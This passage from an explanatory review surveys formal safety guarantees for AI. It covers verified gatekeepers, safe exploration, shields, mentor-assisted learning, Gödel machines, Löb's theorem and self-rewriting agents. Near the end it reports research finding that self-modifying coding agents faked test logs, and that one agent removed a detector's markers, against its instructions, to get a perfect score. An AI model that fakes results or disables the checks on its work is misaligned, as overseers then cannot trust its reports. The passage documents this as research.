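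For the corridor robot, the world model is the list of corridor rules, the specification contains the battery requirement, and the verifier checks the argument for b ≥ p + j. For a more capable system, the specification might limit a probability. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of a British research programme based on these ideas, gives the example of an upper bound on the chance of a harmful outcome, compared with what would happen if the AI did nothing.

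A proof checker can catch a faulty proof, but people still have to trust the world model and the specification. Ammann expects these to become the main things people have to trust as AI produces more of the proofs, and wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases.

### Can anyone model the physical world and people?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that such proofs won't give strong guarantees against the AI threats that matter most. Biology and chemistry have no complete set of rules that a prover could use to derive what will happen. Even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. Dickson expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods, and doubts that AI will remove these obstacles soon enough to help. Somebody would also have to keep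 inspecting the physical equipment, because a proof about the original machine is no use once the machine has changed.

People are particularly hard to model. Smith pointed out that designers can formally specify very little about human behaviour, so they can prove more about a system if nobody can intervene in it. But human judgement kept the false alarm of 1960 from escalating.

Proponents reply that a guarantee was always meant to be relative to a world model. They add that the model can over-approximate, which means including everything that might happen and some things that can't, so it doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen. ARIA's *Funded projects*, a list of the British programme's research teams, gives this as a goal of the theoretical work. The corridor model treats the passer-by this way, assuming only a limit of two blocks per trip and nothing about psychology.

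A designer can also choose a requirement that needs a smaller model. Proving that a DNA synthesiser never makes anything harmful would require a model of the human body, while proving that it makes only sequences on an approved list requires a model of the machine. Somebody still has to decide what belongs on the list.

These replies work only if the model's limits are true and narrow enough to be useful. The two-block limit was useful but false, and under a three-block limit, which might be true, no program can guarantee deliveries on a 10-unit battery. Engineers may find limits that meet both conditions for warehouse stock or for aircraft flight paths near an airport, which Smith regarded as relatively orderly. For an AI that advises a government or talks to millions of people, any realistic limit on how people might respond could be so wide that no useful system would pass.

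Proponents also plan to check the model during use. Ammann's thesis includes monitors that test whether observations are consistent with the model of the environment, and controllers with a verified backup. Like ModelPlex, these help only when a deviation shows up in the measurements while there is still time to recover, which may not be the case for a released pathogen.

The best practical evidence that proofs can matter outside the laboratory comes from software. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. But the seL4 proof relies on a model of computer hardware, which is far simpler than a model of a city or a human body.

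Ammann's thesis accepts that the target of verification may have to shift "from correctness to consistency" for subjects such as climate and economics. Consistency is close to what Smith said all such proofs establish.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is testing these ideas in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. According to the programme's first thesis, published in early 2024, ARIA wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and thereby build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verified "gatekeepers".

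The programme has since dropped an £18 million competition to develop specialised machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then its director, explained that he stopped the competition because general AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for modelling and proof.

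ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of its work on physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in her thesis of May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with verified software. ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI progress, not to the difficulty of modelling the physical world, so the change postpones the test of the dispute with Dickson but doesn't settle it.

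By late 2026, the programme had produced theory, tools and models, but ARIA still described its main demonstrations as future work. The most detailed interim result in ARIA's overview *Safeguarded AI* concerns pharmaceutical supply chains. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising applications, which it is now working with companies to build and test. HASH's *Safeguarded AI* describes Petrinaut, an editor and simulator for models of parallel processes that contributes to the programme's toolkit.

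In the cybersecurity work, teams will use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The current funding page, also called *Safeguarded AI*, requires them to state their assumptions and the kinds of attack they consider. They will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each verified system, which may reveal attacks that the model left out. ARIA has not yet announced the teams selected in the first call, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

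## What can be promised about an agent that learns while acting?

The shuttle program fixes what the corridor robot does in every situation, so one proof can cover all its moves. A learning agent changes its behaviour with experience, and nobody knows at design time which actions it will settle on. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, makes a similar point about agents built on large AI models, which plan their actions at run time for environments that nobody has fully modelled.

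The designer knows the learning rule, the program that turns experience into actions. This rule is a policy, because it gives an action for each history of observations. So the designer can still prove things about it, but any theorem has to hold in every environment the agent might be in, because if the designer knew which one it was, the agent would have little to learn.

### Regret

Many theorems about learning rules limit the agent's regret, which is the reward it misses by not knowing its environment from the start. Over T steps,

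regret(T) = (expected total reward of the best policy) − (expected total reward of the learner).

Suppose each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and a theorem limits regret after T steps to √T. After 10,000 steps, the learner is at most 100 behind the best policy, an average of 0.01 per step. After a million steps, it is at most 1,000 behind, an average of 0.001 per step. Regret that grows more slowly than T is called sublinear, and the average regret per step then goes to zero.

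A regret bound limits the total loss, but not when the losses happen or what causes them. If the corridor robot loses 10 steps' worth of reward each time its battery goes flat and somebody carries it back to the charger, the √T bound allows an average of 100 flat batteries in the first million steps. A guarantee that the average loss eventually goes to zero is closer to liveness than to safety, because enough good steps can make up for any bad beginning. An explicit bound such as √T also sets a deadline for the average loss to fall below any given level.

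### Two doors

Suppose an agent faces two doors. In world L, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and the right door destroys the agent, which then earns nothing. In world R, the doors are swapped. The agent earns nothing while it waits, and until it opens a door, it observes the same things in both worlds.

An agent that is safe in both worlds can never open a door, so it never earns any reward. Suppose the agent is certain to open a door eventually, and let p be the probability that it chooses the left one. Its observations before it opens a door are the same in both worlds, so p is the same too. The agent is therefore destroyed with probability 1 − p in world L and p in world R. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more, and an agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin makes both exactly a half.

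The agent that tosses a coin has regret of about T/2 in both worlds, and the agent that always waits has regret of about T. No learning rule has sublinear regret in both worlds. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a version of this argument in which the agent earns reward until it takes the wrong action. She calls a state a trap if entering it makes regret grow in proportion to T, whatever the agent does next.

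Each world has a policy that is both safe and successful, so a designer who knew the world could solve the problem. The agent doesn't know which world it is in, and a faster computer or more time to think would not help. Nobody can guarantee both safety and liveness unless the designer supplies knowledge that distinguishes the worlds or the agent can get help.

### Assuming that there are no traps

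Much of the theory of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error) avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake. Some theorems assume that it can reach every state from every other state. Others assume that it acts in episodes and returns to the start after each one. These assumptions are reasonable in a simulator, or in a corridor where somebody always rescues a stranded robot.

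Another approach is to compare the agent with the best policy from its current state. An agent that has opened the wrong door then scores perfectly, since no policy could earn anything from there. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that a robotic vehicle can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

Meeting even this weak standard can be dangerous. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best possible from its current position. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes one such agent, Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*,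 proved that, for any event, an agent of this kind will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated.

The proof shows that the agent has to try everything. One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. Some computable world matches everything an agent has seen so far, but gives it maximal reward forever if it jumps once more. An agent that must eventually do well in every computable world can't ignore this one, so it has to jump again, however often it has failed. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7%, and it never stops trying. (The theorem assumes that the true world offers no way to earn near-maximal reward forever, since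 an agent that had found one could stop exploring.)

Cohen and colleagues accept that "incapacitated" is too strong a word for a chess program that cannot destroy itself, but argue that a capable agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities to become that harmless. Some learners explore less. AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises its expected reward given its initial beliefs, may stop exploring when the likely gain no longer outweighs the likely loss, and it then has no guarantee of finding the best policy.

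### Starting from a policy known to be safe

If a designer can supply one safe policy, the agent can start with it and gradually try others. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) states the distinguishing requirement of this problem, that every policy the agent uses along the way must be safe, not just the final one.

Suppose the corridor robot doesn't know how much battery an attempted move uses. The designer knows only that the amount is between 1 and 2 units, and that it differs by at most 0.1 between neighbouring stretches of corridor. The true amount is 1 unit everywhere. The robot starts with 10 units and must allow for two blocks.

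1. A trip to cell 1 and back takes at most four attempts, which use at most 8 units, so it is safe. A trip to cell 2 could use 12.
2. On the first trip, the robot measures 1 unit for the first stretch. The next two stretches can then use at most 1.1 and 1.2 units per attempt, so a trip to cell 3 uses at most 9 units, and the robot can go there.
3. The robot has now measured three stretches, and the last can use at most 1.1. A trip to cell 4 could therefore use 10.4 units.

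The robot never makes a delivery, although the shuttle would do so safely. With an 11-unit battery, the same reasoning would allow the trip. Safe exploration can find only policies that leave some margin for what the agent still doesn't know.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general result of this kind for systems with continuous movement. They write that without prior knowledge nobody can certify any policy as safe. Their theorem assumes that:

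- random disturbances follow a bell curve;
- the designer has an approximate model and a known limit on its error;
- at least one policy stays below the cost limit d, with some margin, in every world that this error limit allows.

Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the agent uses has an expected cost of at most d, in every episode. Under further smoothness assumptions, the agent finishes learning after a finite number of episodes. Its final policy has an expected reward within ε of that of the best policy that keeps a margin and that the agent can reach from its starting policies through a continuous series of safe ones. The agent cannot reach a better policy if every path to it includes unsafe policies.

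The algorithm draws many sample models consistent with the designer's knowledge and adjusts them as data arrive. With enough samples, one of them is probably close to the true model, so the agent uses only policies that are safe in all of them. The proof requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of state variables, though Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice. In two simulated balancing tasks, their agent stayed within the limit throughout, while a version that checked safety only against the average model exceeded it in both.

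In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) give the agent a cautious backup policy. Before each action, their algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the backup. If the limit is 10 and the cost so far is 4, the agent goes ahead when the estimate is 5 but switches to the backup when it is 7. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. The theorem also limits regret during learning, because the total reward that the agent misses grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

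Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with 60 control decisions a second. Over five repetitions, SOOPER earned roughly twice as much reward after training as its backup policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout.

These guarantees are weaker than the safety properties in earlier sections because they limit an average cost, which a single run can exceed. In Vignola and colleagues' race-car test, the cost was the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions, so a policy could meet the limit and still hit the tyres occasionally. Both methods also need somebody to reset the system after each episode. On the cars, both used neural networks, which the proofs do not fully cover.

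The confidence level also has to cover all of training. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies agents that learn from people's judgements instead of a given reward. Its algorithm keeps each update small enough that no safety margin shrinks by more than about half, and the policies over T updates are all safe with probability at least 1 − Tδ. For 95% confidence over 1,000 updates, δ has to be 0.00005.

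Some methods accept violations early on. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), with high probability, violations happen only during an initial estimation phase. The bound on the length of this phase grows with the square of the number of states and the fourth power of the episode length. Early violations may be acceptable for a robot that overheats slightly, but not in the example of the two doors, where the agent cannot recover from the first one.

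### Learning inside a shield

A shield blocks unsafe actions and can protect an agent from the first step of training onwards. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) prove that if the designer knows the relevant probabilities exactly, their shield keeps the probability of reaching an unsafe state below a chosen limit, both during and after training.

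Designers seldom know an environment's transition probabilities exactly. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the designer give a range for each probability. The shield allows exactly the policies that are safe for every value in those ranges. If the ranges are estimated from data, the guarantee holds with the same confidence as the estimates.

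By a standard statistical bound, the robot in the corridor needs about 4,600 attempted moves to estimate the chance of a block to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. It can make these moves safely between cells 0 and 1, close to the charger. But the estimate is useful for the rest of the corridor only if the passer-by behaves the same way there, and the robot can't check this without going there.

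Other shields learn to predict danger without a full model. *ProSh* (2025) gives a guarantee that depends on how accurate its learned estimate of risk is, and its theory covers only worlds in which each action has a single result. The estimate is likely to be worst early in training, when the agent knows least. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) train a similar estimator to predict whether a whole manoeuvre will end safely, so that the shield can look more than a step or two ahead. In simulated city navigation, training was considerably safer than with a shield that judged single steps, and the agent performed its task equally well. This evidence is experimental, so a designer who needs a proof still has to establish how accurate the estimate is.

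### Asking an adviser

If somebody nearby knows which door is safe, the agent can ask. Kosoy's "delegative" agent can hand any decision to an adviser, who then acts in its place while it watches. Her theorem assumes that:

- the world has finitely many states and actions;
- the agent has a list of N hypotheses, one of them true, each describing both the world and how the adviser behaves in it;
- the adviser never enters a trap, and in every state has a probability of more than ε of taking the best action.

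The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it for a while, then picks again. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis that is still plausible. If not, the action might lead into a trap, so the agent delegates to the adviser.

With the two doors, the agent might pick world L, where it would choose the left door. In world R, the adviser would never open that door, so the agent delegates. Once the adviser opens a door, the agent knows which world it is in. If the adviser opens the safe door with 10% probability at each step and otherwise waits, learning this takes 10 delegations on average.

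The general bound covers an agent that values a reward n steps ahead at γⁿ times its full value, so its planning horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. Kosoy proved that its average regret per step is at most a constant times

[N⁶ ln N × (1/ε + A) × (t + 1) × (1 − γ)]^(1/4),

where A is the number of actions and t measures how much an ordinary, recoverable mistake can cost. A horizon 16 times as long halves the bound. The number of delegations grows with the fourth root of the horizon, so it only doubles.

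This worst-case bound can be very loose. With 10 hypotheses, three actions, ε = 0.1, t = 0 and a constant of 1, it falls below 10% only when the horizon reaches about 300 billion steps. Still, the theorem shows that a learner can avoid traps, earn close to the maximum and need help less and less often without resets.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) drops the assumption of finitely many states. Its agent assigns a probability to each world model in a possibly infinite list. The agent takes the most probable models until their total probability reaches β, such as 95%, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models. If every option has a worst-case value of zero, or if the agent estimates that a mentor might do much better, it asks the mentor. In the two-door example, an agent that gives both worlds equal probability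 asks the mentor, because every option has a worst-case value of zero.

If the true world and the mentor's policy are both among the agent's models, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter also proved a safety result. Take any event that has never happened, such as a particular catastrophe, and let w be the agent's initial belief in a model that matches the true world until the event happens and gives no reward afterwards. The probability that the agent never causes the event before the mentor does is at least

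1 − (1 − β)/w.

If w is one in a thousand, β has to be 99.999% for the bound to reach 99%. The proof works because the model in which the event is fatal predicts everything correctly until the event happens, so evidence can't lower its probability relative to that of the true model. If β is high enough, the fatal model therefore probably stays among those the agent considers, and any plan that causes the event then has a worst-case value of zero.

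The agent's models only have to be rich enough to detect the catastrophe, so the designer doesn't have to describe it or even think of it. But the agent is just as cautious about harmless novelties. Cohen and Hutter's agent can also be computed only with very simple models, and the theorem gives no limit on how long the agent takes to match the mentor.

In a simulation, Cohen and colleagues tested a related agent, Mentee, on a 10-by-10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap with a permanent penalty. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee asked for help on 6.7% of steps. Over 20 runs, it earned more reward than both its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

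An agent that can ask a mentor for help also needs to be able to apply the advice in other states. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that, in general, an agent must either ask constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and others (2025) therefore assume that advice for one state is nearly as good in similar states, and that the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn. Their agent considers an action and asks for help if the current state is too far from every state in which it has seen the mentor take that action.

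If n numbers describe a state, regret and requests for help both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps. Regret here is the agent's shortfall against a mentor who starts from the same place, so it includes losses from traps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls to 10% after 10,000 steps if n = 1, and after 10²² steps if n = 10. Plaut and colleagues expect that giving the agent a set of examples offline would improve this considerably. The result also requires the agent to recognise unfamiliar states perfectly, which no current method can do.

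An agent without a mentor may still be able to do nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) describes an agent that can abstain on unfamiliar inputs. The agent's regret is sublinear if the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The designer has to know that abstaining is safe, which is plausible for a program that recommends treatments to a doctor but not for a car in the middle of a motorway.

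## What can be proved about an agent that rewrites itself?

The guarantees for learning agents assume that the learning rule never changes. An agent that can edit its own program could replace that rule, along with any shield or monitor its designer installed. If the corridor robot replaces the shuttle program with one it wrote, the battery proof no longer applies, because the designer proved it only for the shuttle. For a proof to still hold after the first rewrite, it has to cover how the agent decides what to rewrite.

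The designer can't get such a proof by predicting what a more capable program will do. In its technical research agenda, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley explains that if an agent could work out in advance what its successor would do in every situation, the successor would be no smarter than the agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. MIRI uses the term "Vingean reflection" for reasoning about a successor without predicting its actions.

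People already reason this way informally. When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov, its programmers did not know which moves it would make. But they knew how it searched through possible games, and the online article *Vingean reflection* points out that this knowledge justified their belief that it would play to win.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed an agent that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can express statements about itself. The designer supplies:

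- a utility function, such as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life
- axioms describing the hardware, the environment, the value of each outcome and the machine's own initial program
- an initial policy for acting in the world, which may be poor
- a proof searcher, which looks for useful rewrites while the machine acts

The machine then works as follows:

1. The proof searcher runs many small programs that build proofs. They can only add an axiom, apply a rule of inference, delete a line or record something the machine has observed about its own memory, so they can't produce an invalid proof.
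2. One of these programs proposes a rewrite and tries to prove the target theorem, which states that switching to the rewrite at a particular time t has higher utility than not switching.
3. If it finds a proof and time t has not yet passed, the machine switches at t. The rewrite may replace almost everything, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that making it is better than waiting for the proof searcher to find another. This is because "not switching" means continuing to search, so its utility already includes every rewrite the machine might find later. If waiting for a later rewrite were better, the target theorem would be false. The utility of switching likewise includes any further rewrites the new program makes.

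Schmidhuber finished this proof on paper before any such machine existed, and it covers rewrites that nobody has thought of. The remaining work happens online, when the machine searches for a particular rewrite and proves it useful.

The theorem assumes that the utility function is formal and the axioms are consistent. The axioms also have to be true of the world, like the model behind any other proof about an agent.

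"Globally optimal" is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds. The theorem compares a rewrite only with what the current program would otherwise do, so a rewrite meets the standard more easily if the proof searcher is poor. If the utility function is an average, a rewrite can carry a risk of disaster as long as the expected gains outweigh it, though Schmidhuber notes that a designer could use worst-case performance instead. The machine may also never rewrite itself. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some true statements can't be proved from the axioms, and Schmidhuber points out that in some environments the machine can never prove a target theorem.

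### Why nobody has run a full version

Some target theorems are easy to prove. Schmidhuber's example is a machine that starts with a long, unrewarding set-up phase in a world where pressing a lever earns the maximum reward. A short proof shows that the machine should stop setting up and press the lever. For a robot in a city, somebody would first have to write true axioms about the city that are strong enough to prove something useful.

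The search is also extremely slow. The initial proof searcher gives each proof-building program w a probability P(w), which falls exponentially with the program's length, and divides its time among the programs accordingly. If w needs f steps to find a proof, the whole search takes about f/P(w) steps. If the programming language has 10 instructions and the right program is 20 instructions long, P(w) is 10⁻²⁰. If that program needs 1,000 steps, the search takes about 10²³ steps, or roughly three million years at a billion steps per second. Schmidhuber calls the method optimal because he counts 1/P(w) as a constant, since it does not grow with the difficulty of the problem. The machine could also rewrite its searcher to be faster, but it would first have to find a proof that justifies the change.

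According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no one had found a feasible implementation until powerful language-model agents arrived. People then built systems that used a test instead of the proof.

### Löb's theorem

Even with a faster search, it would be difficult to prove that a rewrite is good if the rewritten agent will keep acting on proofs. The proof has to show that acting on those later proofs will turn out well, and a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 limits how far a proof system can prove that its own theorems are true.

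Let T be a proof system that can handle basic arithmetic, and let Prov(φ) stand for "T proves φ". Anyone who relies on T believes that if T proves φ, then φ is true. Löb's theorem states that T can prove this about a statement φ only if it can prove φ itself:

if T proves "Prov(φ) → φ", then T proves φ.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "Prov(φ) → φ", and let T′ be T with "φ is false" added as an axiom. Then T′ proves that T does not prove φ. Since adding "φ is false" to T causes a contradiction exactly when T proves φ, T′ thereby proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, T′ is inconsistent, and therefore T proves φ.

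### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed how this affects an agent that acts only on proofs. They wanted agents that would approve building very similar agents, which would do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

Suppose a parent agent takes an action only if it has proved in T that the action is safe. The parent is considering a successor that thinks faster but follows the same rule and uses the same T.

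1. The parent reads the successor's program and proves that the successor takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. The parent doesn't know which actions these will be, so it needs a general statement: for every action a, if T proves "a is safe", then a is safe.
3. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about an action only if it can prove outright that the action is safe.

The parent would therefore have to prove every possible action safe in advance, including the unsafe ones. For a loaded corridor robot in cell 3 with 4 units of battery and one block still possible, moving outward is unsafe, so a sound T has no proof that the move is safe. By Löb's theorem, T also can't prove "if T proves this move safe, then it is safe". Nor can the parent prove that T has no proof of the move's safety. An inconsistent system proves everything, so the parent would be proving T consistent,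 which it can't do. The parent could only go through the successor's entire search in advance, which the Vingean principle rules out.

The obstacle also prevents the agent from trusting itself. *Vingean Reflection*, a forum post on the open problems from a MIRI workshop, gives the example of an agent that proves a difficult statement and writes it in a notebook. A week later it reads the entry and knows it must have proved the statement, but can't conclude that the statement is true. Most such agents with a strict safety requirement would want to destroy themselves, because they can't prove that they will be safe in the future.

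### Trusting a weaker system

A stronger proof system can prove that everything a weaker one proves is true. Adding the axiom that everything a system T₀ proves is true gives a stronger system, T₁. Adding the same kind of axiom about T₁ gives T₂, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. But each successor can prove less than the agent that approved it, and after ten rewrites the agent can't approve any successor that relies on proofs.

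Herreshoff found an infinite descending sequence of systems, called Marcello's waterfall, in which each system proves that the next is sound. An agent that uses it still can't trust an exact copy of itself, so it has to rewrite itself at every step.

The waterfall also has a problem with liveness, called the procrastination paradox. Suppose a loaded corridor robot in cell 0 has to prove that its next action leads to a delivery. It can prove that waiting does, because it trusts its next version to get the parcel delivered. Every later version can use the same argument, so the parcel never leaves the cell. The argument lacks a ranking function. If the robot instead had to prove that the parcel would arrive within 6 steps, each wait would leave the next version with one fewer step. A modified design, the consistency waterfall, avoids the paradox, but it too has to rewrite itself at every step.

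### Trusting the same system for one step less

Parametric polymorphism, also called model polymorphism, lets an agent approve a successor that uses exactly the same proof system. It extends T with a number κ, whose value is unspecified, and a limited form of self-trust: if T proves a statement about κ, and κ is greater than zero, then the statement is true of κ − 1.

The agent now acts only on a proof that nothing bad will happen in the next κ steps. The parent proves that its own step is safe. It also knows that the successor will act only on a proof covering κ steps, so by the new axiom the κ − 1 steps after the parent's are safe, which makes κ safe steps in total. The argument works for any κ, so it covers runs of any length. Löb's theorem doesn't block it, because the axiom applies only when κ is not zero, and T can't prove that κ is not zero.

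Parametric polymorphism also avoids the procrastination paradox, but an agent that uses it trusts itself only about the future. Suppose the agent faces a hard decision and sees that an identical agent has already worked out what to do in the same situation. Copying the answer would save time, but the agent can't justify doing so, because it would have to trust the other agent for all κ steps and the axiom covers only κ − 1.

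Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar began implementing the idea in the proof assistant HOL in 2015. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes an external review of the paper. In its response, MIRI quotes a reviewer who placed the project in the "high-risk-high-reward quadrant" and reports that follow-on work had been slow because of rough edges in HOL.

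### Trust without proof

Real agents are usually uncertain, so another approach replaces proof with probability. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. That removes one barrier, but according to MIRI's agenda, many similar obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics. One such system, by Paul Christiano, has its own version of the procrastination paradox.

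*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves some positive results about whether agents that maximise expected utility would ever prefer to modify themselves. These agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation.

If an agent chooses its whole policy in one calculation, and the world responds only to what the agent does and not to the code behind it, then the agent has no reason to prefer modifying itself. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it and is just as good. But this agent never has to trust a later decision, because it settles every response in advance.

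Their main theorem covers an agent that makes one decision at a time and knows only that it will make later decisions by the same rule. Such an agent can have a good reason to modify itself. Suppose it must press a red or green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that its other choice is green, it expects more money from pressing red. It can then end up with $5, so it would gain from a modification that made it press green both times.

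The theorem therefore assumes that the agent expects no such coordination problems. It also assumes that a modification changes the agent's response to only one observation and can't trigger further modifications. Finally, it assumes that the agent's estimate of how well it will choose later is at least as high as it would be if the agent already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and concede that this last assumption almost violates the Vingean principle. They describe their results as mathematical sketches.

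A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes that assumption. If the agent underestimates the value of its later choice by at most ε, no self-modification looks more than ε better to it than leaving itself alone. To rule out a preference for self-modification in the long run, the error has to shrink to zero for all modifications at once as the agent learns.

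Even the exact theorem shows only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to change its goal. An agent with a harmful goal would have just as little reason to change it, so the designer still has to get the original goal right.

### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

In a 2013 conversation (MIRI, 2014), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt doubted that people in AI widely saw this kind of self-reference as an important problem. Critics of the research point out that humans predict their own behaviour fairly well without proving that their reasoning is sound. They add that engineers routinely prove things about programs even though the general problem is undecidable, and that an agent can do the same if it chooses rewrites that are easy to verify.

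The corridor robot, for example, could install a new planner that it doesn't understand. It would put the planner behind the battery filter described earlier and prove that the filter keeps b ≥ p + j true. The filter does simple arithmetic and doesn't search for proofs, so the robot never has to assume that whatever T proves is true.

Defenders reply that this works only while the parent can verify the part of the successor that matters. They are concerned with an agent whose millionth version uses design principles that neither the designer nor the first version could understand. The first version can't check a filter in that design, so it can only argue that each version builds only safe successors, which brings back the obstacle. Defenders also don't think ordinary judgement is reliable enough for so many rewrites. If each of a million rewrites has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong,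 the chance that all of them go well is about 37%.

In the abstract of their report on Vingean reflection, which appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Nate Soares acknowledged that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but called proofs the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

The critics are more convincing about agents that do not change their proof checker. The AI agents that helped to verify the xv6 kernel did not have to prove their own reasoning sound, because their work had to pass a fixed checker. The defenders' argument applies to agents that would also replace the checker, or the standard it applies, and justify the replacement by proof. Nobody has built an agent that does this over many generations, so the disagreement is mostly about future systems.

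### Rewrites that pass a fixed gate

A designer can avoid much of the problem by letting the agent change everything except the program that approves changes. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies this to programming languages whose programs can change the rules of the language as they run. A person, a search program or a language model proposes a change with a proof, and a small trusted checker, called the gate, accepts or rejects it.

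In Amin's main example, the gate requires every change to be a conservative extension, which may add behaviour but must preserve existing behaviour. Normally a number can't act as a function, but one proposal makes the expression (2 3 4) evaluate to the product, 24, and leaves (+ 1 2) equal to 3. It comes with a Lean proof that it preserves existing behaviour, so the gate accepts it. Another proposal would double every numerical result, so that (+ 1 2) became 6. No such proof can exist for this change, so the gate rejects it.

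The guarantee is an invariant that the language still extends the original after any number of changes, because each admitted change preserves the behaviour of the version before it. The designer can prove this offline without knowing what changes anyone will propose. Like a shield, the gate doesn't require progress, so a system that never changed would pass.

Amin's system can also modify the criteria that a gate applies, but only through another gate one level up. The checker remains trusted throughout, so the system never has to prove its own soundness. Amin leaves open which combinations of system and gate can work. Unlike most agents, the example also benefits from the exact rules of a programming language and an exact definition of "preserves existing behaviour".

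### Testing changes instead of proving them

Schmidhuber's machine must ignore improvements it can't prove. This didn't trouble him, because he thought humans couldn't do much with them either. But people often adopt unproved improvements after trying them out, and so does the system that Jenny Zhang and colleagues describe in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025).

The system keeps an archive of coding agents, each consisting of a fixed language model and the code that directs it. In each round, it selects agents from the archive to modify their own code. It tests the new agents on programming tasks and adds to the archive only those that still work and can still edit code. Agents with mediocre scores can stay, because a later improvement may build on them. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming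 languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

Zhang and colleagues also reported that some agents claimed to have run tests that they had never run, and produced fake logs of the results. When the researchers set the system to fix this, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector used to find invented results, although its instructions forbade this. The score therefore did not show whether the agent had stopped inventing results.

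Even an honest test can miss failures in cases it doesn't include. A rewrite that would strand the corridor robot on one trip in 1,000 has about a 94% chance of passing a test of 60 trips. A system that tries 100 such rewrites would accept about 94 of them.

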